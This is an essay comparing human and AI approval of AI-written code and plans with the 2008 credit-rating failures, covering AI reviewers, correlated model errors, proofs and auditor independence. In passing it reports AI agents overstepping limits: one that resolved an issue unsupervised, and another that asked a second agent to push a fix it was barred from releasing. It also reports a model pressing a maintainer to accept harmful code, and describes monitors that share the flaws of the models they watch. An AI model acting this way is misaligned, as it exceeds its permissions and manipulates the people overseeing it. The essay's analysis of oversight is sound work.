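The *Financial Times* had earlier linked a December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding tool called Kiro. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a person who had set up access permissions incorrectly. Both could be true, since an agent can only damage what its permissions let it reach. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

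Nobody has shown that AI caused the large outages of November 2026, which affected Microsoft and US air traffic, among others. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*). A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute provided clearer evidence of a different danger, when an AI model pressed a real project's maintainer to accept harmful code.

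These few cases can't show how often AI-written code causes incidents. Companies rarely publish the approval history of a faulty change, and they have good reason to dispute whether AI was responsible.

### Teams that approve changes without reading every line

Some companies have decided that people shouldn't have to read every change. At Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools, an AI agent reviews and merges 58 percent of the pull requests in the company's largest code repository. Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9, but that doesn't show that the changes were as safe as before. Cloudflare uses several specialized AI reviewers and a coordinating agent that can approve clean code or block a merge.

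Some evidence about defects comes from Intercom, which makes customer service software. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system in which separate AI reviewers check different things, such as whether a change matches its stated purpose. According to Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company automatically approves 19 percent of its pull requests. Deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds.

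This is a good result, but the automatic approvals may not have caused it. Intercom didn't automatically approve the other 81 percent of its pull requests, and it may have improved its tests or releases at the same time. The figures also come from Intercom itself, and Anthropic repeats them in an article about practices it wants customers to adopt. A fairer test would randomly assign similar changes to human or AI approval and count the faults that each let through.

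Anthropic also now relies heavily on AI reviewers. Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, says Claude writes about 80 percent of the code the company merges. Several AI systems review each pull request, and some parts of the code still require human approval. For the rest, the company logs the reasons for automated approvals, and people check a sample chosen by risk. The company estimates that its current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

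Anthropic has given different accounts of how closely its engineers must read AI-written code. O'Reilly reported that they still had to understand every line an agent wrote "for now", while Manji cites an October 2026 company post saying they review the intent of a change rather than every line. Reviewing intent is quicker, but it works only if something else checks that the code does what its author intended.

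Teams use staged release and rollback to limit the damage when these checks fail. A company with a million users might send a new version to 10,000 of them and watch for errors. If the new version breaks payments, the company can restore the old one before the other 990,000 users are affected, even if nobody understood the fault in advance. Honeycomb similarly tries to make each failure easy to contain instead of keeping the number of incidents constant.

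This works best for faults that appear quickly and are easy to reverse. Woodruff reports that Microsoft's November outage came from a bug that had been running worldwide for more than three months before a particular kind of load triggered it. A short trial with a few users could easily have missed it. Rollback also can't recover confidential data that a faulty program has already sent to strangers.

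Human approval can still be useful when the approver has a simpler question to answer than whether the code is correct. Clinton describes an AI agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents but was not allowed to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent to push a fix, and a human review stopped the attempt. A reviewer could have seen the problem from the agent's permissions, without knowing whether the fix was correct.

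## Where the comparison between 2008 and AI output holds and where it fails

Most writers who compare AI with 2008 liken the organizations that assess AI companies to the rating agencies. Fewer have compared a person approving an AI system's plan or code to a committee approving a CDO. The two comparisons need to be tested separately. The rating agencies had a conflict of interest because issuers paid them, but a reviewer inside a company may have no such conflict and still not understand what they approve.

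### Who has compared AI with the credit ratings of 2008

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set safety goals and require AI companies to buy regulation from competing private regulators, which governments would license and supervise. They call the rating agencies "a cautionary tale" for their proposal. From the 1930s, US rules stopped banks from buying securities that the agencies considered speculative. In 1973 the SEC tied securities firms' capital to the ratings of agencies it recognized. The agencies also began to charge issuers instead of investors. Issuers were then buying both an opinion and permission to sell to regulated buyers. The agencies had no direct supervisor and little fear of lawsuits.

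Clark and Hadfield conclude that governments must supervise private regulators, protect competition among them, and be able to punish those that fail. The need for credible punishment is well supported, because so many rules referred to ratings that no government could easily have stopped using them. The case for competition is weaker, because Moody's lost most of its market share in commercial mortgage securities when it tightened its standards, and more competitors would have given issuers more alternatives to it. Clark and Hadfield recognize that private regulators may compete by lowering their standards, so competition depends on the government supervision that they also recommend.

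*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) warns that AI will give financial firms "a new layer of deniability". Prosecutors can charge a trader who breaks the law, but if an AI system breaks it while maximizing profit, its operator can claim not to have expected it. Citigroup's executives gave a similar defense when they said they had relied on ratings. How well this defense works depends largely on the law. Britain fined TSB's former chief information officer for relying on a supplier's assurance without enough evidence, and a regulator could apply the same standard to someone who relied on an AI system.

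*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission discussion site, compares software that monitors AI systems to credit ratings before 2008. It argues that in both cases the companies being assessed pay for the assessment, and regulators accept the result instead of judging for themselves. It adds that the monitoring software often runs on the same models as the systems it monitors, so both are likely to fail in the same way. The post also treats one law firm's filing of invented citations as conclusive proof that human review can't work, which a single case can't establish. It contains no measurements, but researchers have measured how often models share errors.

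### What the two kinds of approval have in common

In both cases, the maker can fit the product to the test. ABN Amro did this with the CPDO, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training produced programs that passed the few tests reviewers were likely to try. Danielsson and Uthemann expect financial firms to tune their AI systems to any benchmark that supervisors set, and they suggest keeping the benchmark's design partly vague. Keeping the test from the maker is easier with code than it was with ratings. Moody's published its CDO method and banks designed deals around it, but a code reviewer can write a new test after the code arrives.

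Approvers also reuse what the maker gives them. S&P accepted ABN Amro's wrong figure for volatility, and a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary and runs only the agent's tests is in a similar position. The reviewer can always open the code, but access to the evidence makes little difference unless someone has the job of checking it. S&P could have calculated the volatility from the indices' history, but nobody did.

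UBS approved its super-senior tranches deal by deal until it held about $50 billion of them. The tranches all depended on the same housing market and lost value together. Software teams also approve changes one at a time, but faults in those changes can be unrelated. Suppose a team merges 263 changes in two weeks, as Bashi AI did, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a serious fault. The team should expect two or three faults, and has a 93 percent chance of at least one. The faults will probably appear at different times, so the team can fix them one by one. Code carries a danger similar to UBS's if one AI system wrote all the changes and misunderstood the same business rule each time.

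The amount of work needing approval has also grown faster than the number of people who can check it. Moody's deal volume rose by 50 percent a year while banks hired away its analysts. Clark and Hadfield describe a similar shortage in aviation, where one US inspector was responsible for almost 400 people doing work on the regulator's behalf and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Unlike Moody's, a software company can add AI reviewers within minutes. How much they help depends on whether they catch the faults that the AI author missed.

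### When the reviewer makes the author's mistakes

Suppose an AI system produces 100 faulty changes, and each AI reviewer independently misses 20 percent of them. Three reviewers together would miss fewer than one on average. But if half of the faulty changes come from a misunderstanding that all the models share, no AI reviewer can detect that half.

| AI reviewers | Faults missed if all errors are independent | Faults missed if half are shared |
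|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |

When reviewers share errors, the second and third catch few additional faults, and even a hundred reviewers would miss 50 faults. Moody's diversity score had a similar limit for CDOs that held only subprime securities.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as they improved.

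Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and a company approves any answer they agree on. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 40 questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If both are wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the company approves 60 wrong answers instead of about 13.

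These studies are from 2025 and mostly used multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how often today's coding agents miss faults in each other's code. Reviewing code is also a different task from writing it, and a model may detect a fault in finished code that it would have introduced if it had written the code.

People share errors too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of those cases, far more than independent errors would have produced. Before 2008, analysts at competing banks also made much the same mistakes about house prices. A second person who signs off may therefore miss the same errors as the first.

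Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that supervisors use different AI systems from the firms they supervise, because a shared system might lead a bank into misconduct and then fail to flag it for the supervisor. They also warn that if most firms buy from the same few suppliers, one mistake could affect all of them at once, which would be closer to 2008 than a bug at a single company. But the 2025 measurements suggest that changing suppliers only partly solves the problem. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as running the program on real data, are less likely to repeat its mistakes.

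### Tests that a CDO never had

The biggest difference between a CDO and code is that a team can run code before approving it, release it to a few users, and restore the old version if it fails. Mortgage CDOs had only one real test, a national fall in house prices, and it came after investors had bought them.

Lloyd Blankfein, who ran Goldman Sachs during the crisis, is less confident about testing. In a *Fortune* article on Wall Street's caution about AI agents, he says the problem with AI is that "we don't have the ability to test whether it's right or not" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Blankfein, who was not comparing AI with CDOs, also described a demanding test in which Goldman ran old and new systems side by side for years and expected the new one to be perfect on the last 49 of 50 runs. A company can run the same test on AI-written code.

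Even this test can miss rare failures. A system that fails on 5 percent of runs has an 8 percent chance of passing 49 runs in a row, and a system that fails only in a market panic could pass every run in a calm decade.

Many plans are harder to test than code. If a company buys a competitor or moves all its customers to a new computer system in one weekend, it learns whether the plan works only by carrying it out, and may be unable to reverse it. Splitting a plan into stages can help, for example by moving 1,000 customers first. But a trial reveals only the problems that arise under its own conditions. An investor who bought a small piece of a CDO in 2005 as an experiment would have received every payment for a while and learned nothing about how the CDO would perform in a housing crash.

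Danielsson and Uthemann sort financial tasks by criteria that also apply to plans, including how much data there is, how clear the objective is, and how much harm a mistake would do. They expect AI to do well at routine fraud checks, where data is plentiful and mistakes do little harm, and to be far less reliable in a global financial crisis, which has almost no precedents. They also say it "might be wishful thinking" to hope that keeping AI in an advisory role would preserve human control. If the system prepares all the options and makes all but one look disastrous, the person approving the plan has little left to decide.

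### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than testing. It requires an argument written in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the argument only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with an argument that only specialists can follow. If AI agents write out such an argument in a form that a proof checker accepts, nobody has to read all of their work to trust the logic. The checker applies the same rules however persuasive the author is, and it can catch errors that the agents miss.

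But a person still has to confirm that the agents proved the right statement. Suppose the formal version said that for any a, b and c, there is some n greater than 2 for which the equation fails. This sounds similar but is easy to prove. If the equation holds for n = 3, then c is larger than both a and b. Multiplying both sides by c gives c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³, which is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, so the equation fails for n = 4. A proof checker would accept this argument, and someone who saw only the word "verified" might think the checker had confirmed Fermat's theorem. The reviewer must also check that the symbols have their usual meanings and that the proof rests on no extra assumptions.

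This is manageable for Fermat's theorem because the statement fits on one line. The equivalent for a program is a specification, which is easier to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification for a bank's payment system could run to hundreds of pages, and the approver might understand it no better than they understand the code.

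Formal verification also can't show that the assumptions match the world. A machine-checked proof of Vasicek's formula would have been correct in 2006, but an analyst who entered too low a default rate and correlation would still have understated a tranche's risk many times over.

### Rival remedies and their weaknesses

One way to improve approval is to require people to understand what they submit. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The call for papers requires all authors to be human and take responsibility for the work, and limits each author to five papers. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. AI may help with the slides,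 according to the *Author Video Instructions*, but a listed author must give the talk and be visible.

The rule should expose authors who can't explain their own results, but it doesn't show that the results are correct. Someone can explain the main idea of a proof well and still miss an error in it. Reviewers may also reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so the conference could lose some good papers by bad speakers.

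Checking the videos also takes time. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If three members of the 99-person committee watched each video, and the videos averaged 25 minutes, each member would spend about 21 hours watching, but reviewers don't have to watch them. The organizers describe the rules as experiments, and authors will not learn the decisions until February 2027.

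In 2008, a rule like this would have caught some buyers and sellers who didn't understand their products, such as the firm that sold CPDO notes to Australian councils. It would not have stopped ABN Amro, whose staff could have explained the CPDO well. By the time S&P rated the councils' notes, its staff knew what was wrong with the rating. Understanding helps only if the person who has it wants to stop a bad product and has the power to do so, which is why effective challenge requires independence and standing as well as skill.

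Independent tests reduce how much an approver needs to understand, because the approver can reject a product that fails a test without knowing why it failed. But a test helps only where someone applies it, and S&P never used its Depression-based test on the loans beneath a CDO. A company that relies on tests must therefore have someone decide what to test, and that person can make the same mistake as everyone else. Tests are also least useful for plans that a company can carry out only once.

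Legal liability gives approvers a reason to check a document, however long it is, but doesn't give them the time. The post on liability laundering describes a radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings per shift, which leaves about 29 seconds for each if the shift is eight hours. The radiologist is liable for every reading but can't examine them properly, so the signature mainly protects the hospital. A liable signer could refuse to work this way, but Michalek's experience at Moody's shows the risk to a careful reviewer whose employer wants speed. Liability would be more effective if it also fell on the managers who decide how much each person must approve.

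The last option is to approve only artifacts that are simple enough to understand. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees followed this rule by refusing to deal in CDOs made of other CDOs. Firms that follow it may lose business for years to competitors that don't, and an artifact can look simple when it isn't. UBS's super-senior tranches looked simple because the bank's reports showed almost no risk. A software team can also satisfy a limit on the size of changes by splitting a large change into twenty small ones, none of which shows what the whole will do.

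For code, independent tests are the best place to start, because a team can repeat them with little effort and keep the ones that find faults. For a plan that can't be tried, a company has to rely more on simplicity and on a reviewer who can safely say no. The company could also borrow STOC's method by having the person who proposes the plan explain, without the AI system's help, what would make it fail.

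### Whether outside auditors would have the rating agencies' conflict

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on AI safety. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

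If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have much the same reason to please its client as a rating agency had. With only six companies in the accord, losing one client could be very costly. But the companies may press their auditors less than banks pressed rating agencies. Banks needed a triple-A rating to sell a CDO's senior tranches to many investors, and they could take each new deal to another agency. Under a voluntary accord, a company can release a model without a favorable audit, which also means that an unfavorable one might change nothing. If governments or large customers began to require a clean audit, the pressure on auditors would grow, as it did on rating agencies once regulators relied on ratings.

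The order of the deadlines is also a concern, because the companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls. If the companies write these standards themselves and the auditors only check compliance, the audits will resemble the OCC's review of Citibank, which established that the bank had an approval process but did not determine how much its liquidity puts could cost.

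Auditors can also depend on AI companies in ways that don't involve fees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes close ties between the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, and the industry through donors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman argues that the group's independence standard misses recent employment and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop evaluators, even those that charge nothing, from worrying that they could lose access to a company's next model if they write a harsh report. Banks hired Moody's analysts, which created a similar problem because an analyst might hesitate to offend a future employer.

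Bak-Coleman, a severe critic, considers these evaluations captured by the industry. Ties to the industry give evaluators a reason to be lenient, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators are also criticized for their links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with the dangers of AI. Those links could push an evaluator toward harsher findings.

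Independent auditors would still need reliable methods. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit may also describe a model that the company has since updated, just as Moody's rated CDOs before their managers had finished buying the assets.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay for audits with industry fees, and assign an auditor to each job. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers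 assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging whether an AI system is safe, so the same changes might achieve less with AI auditors. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes an opt-in fee system, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out.
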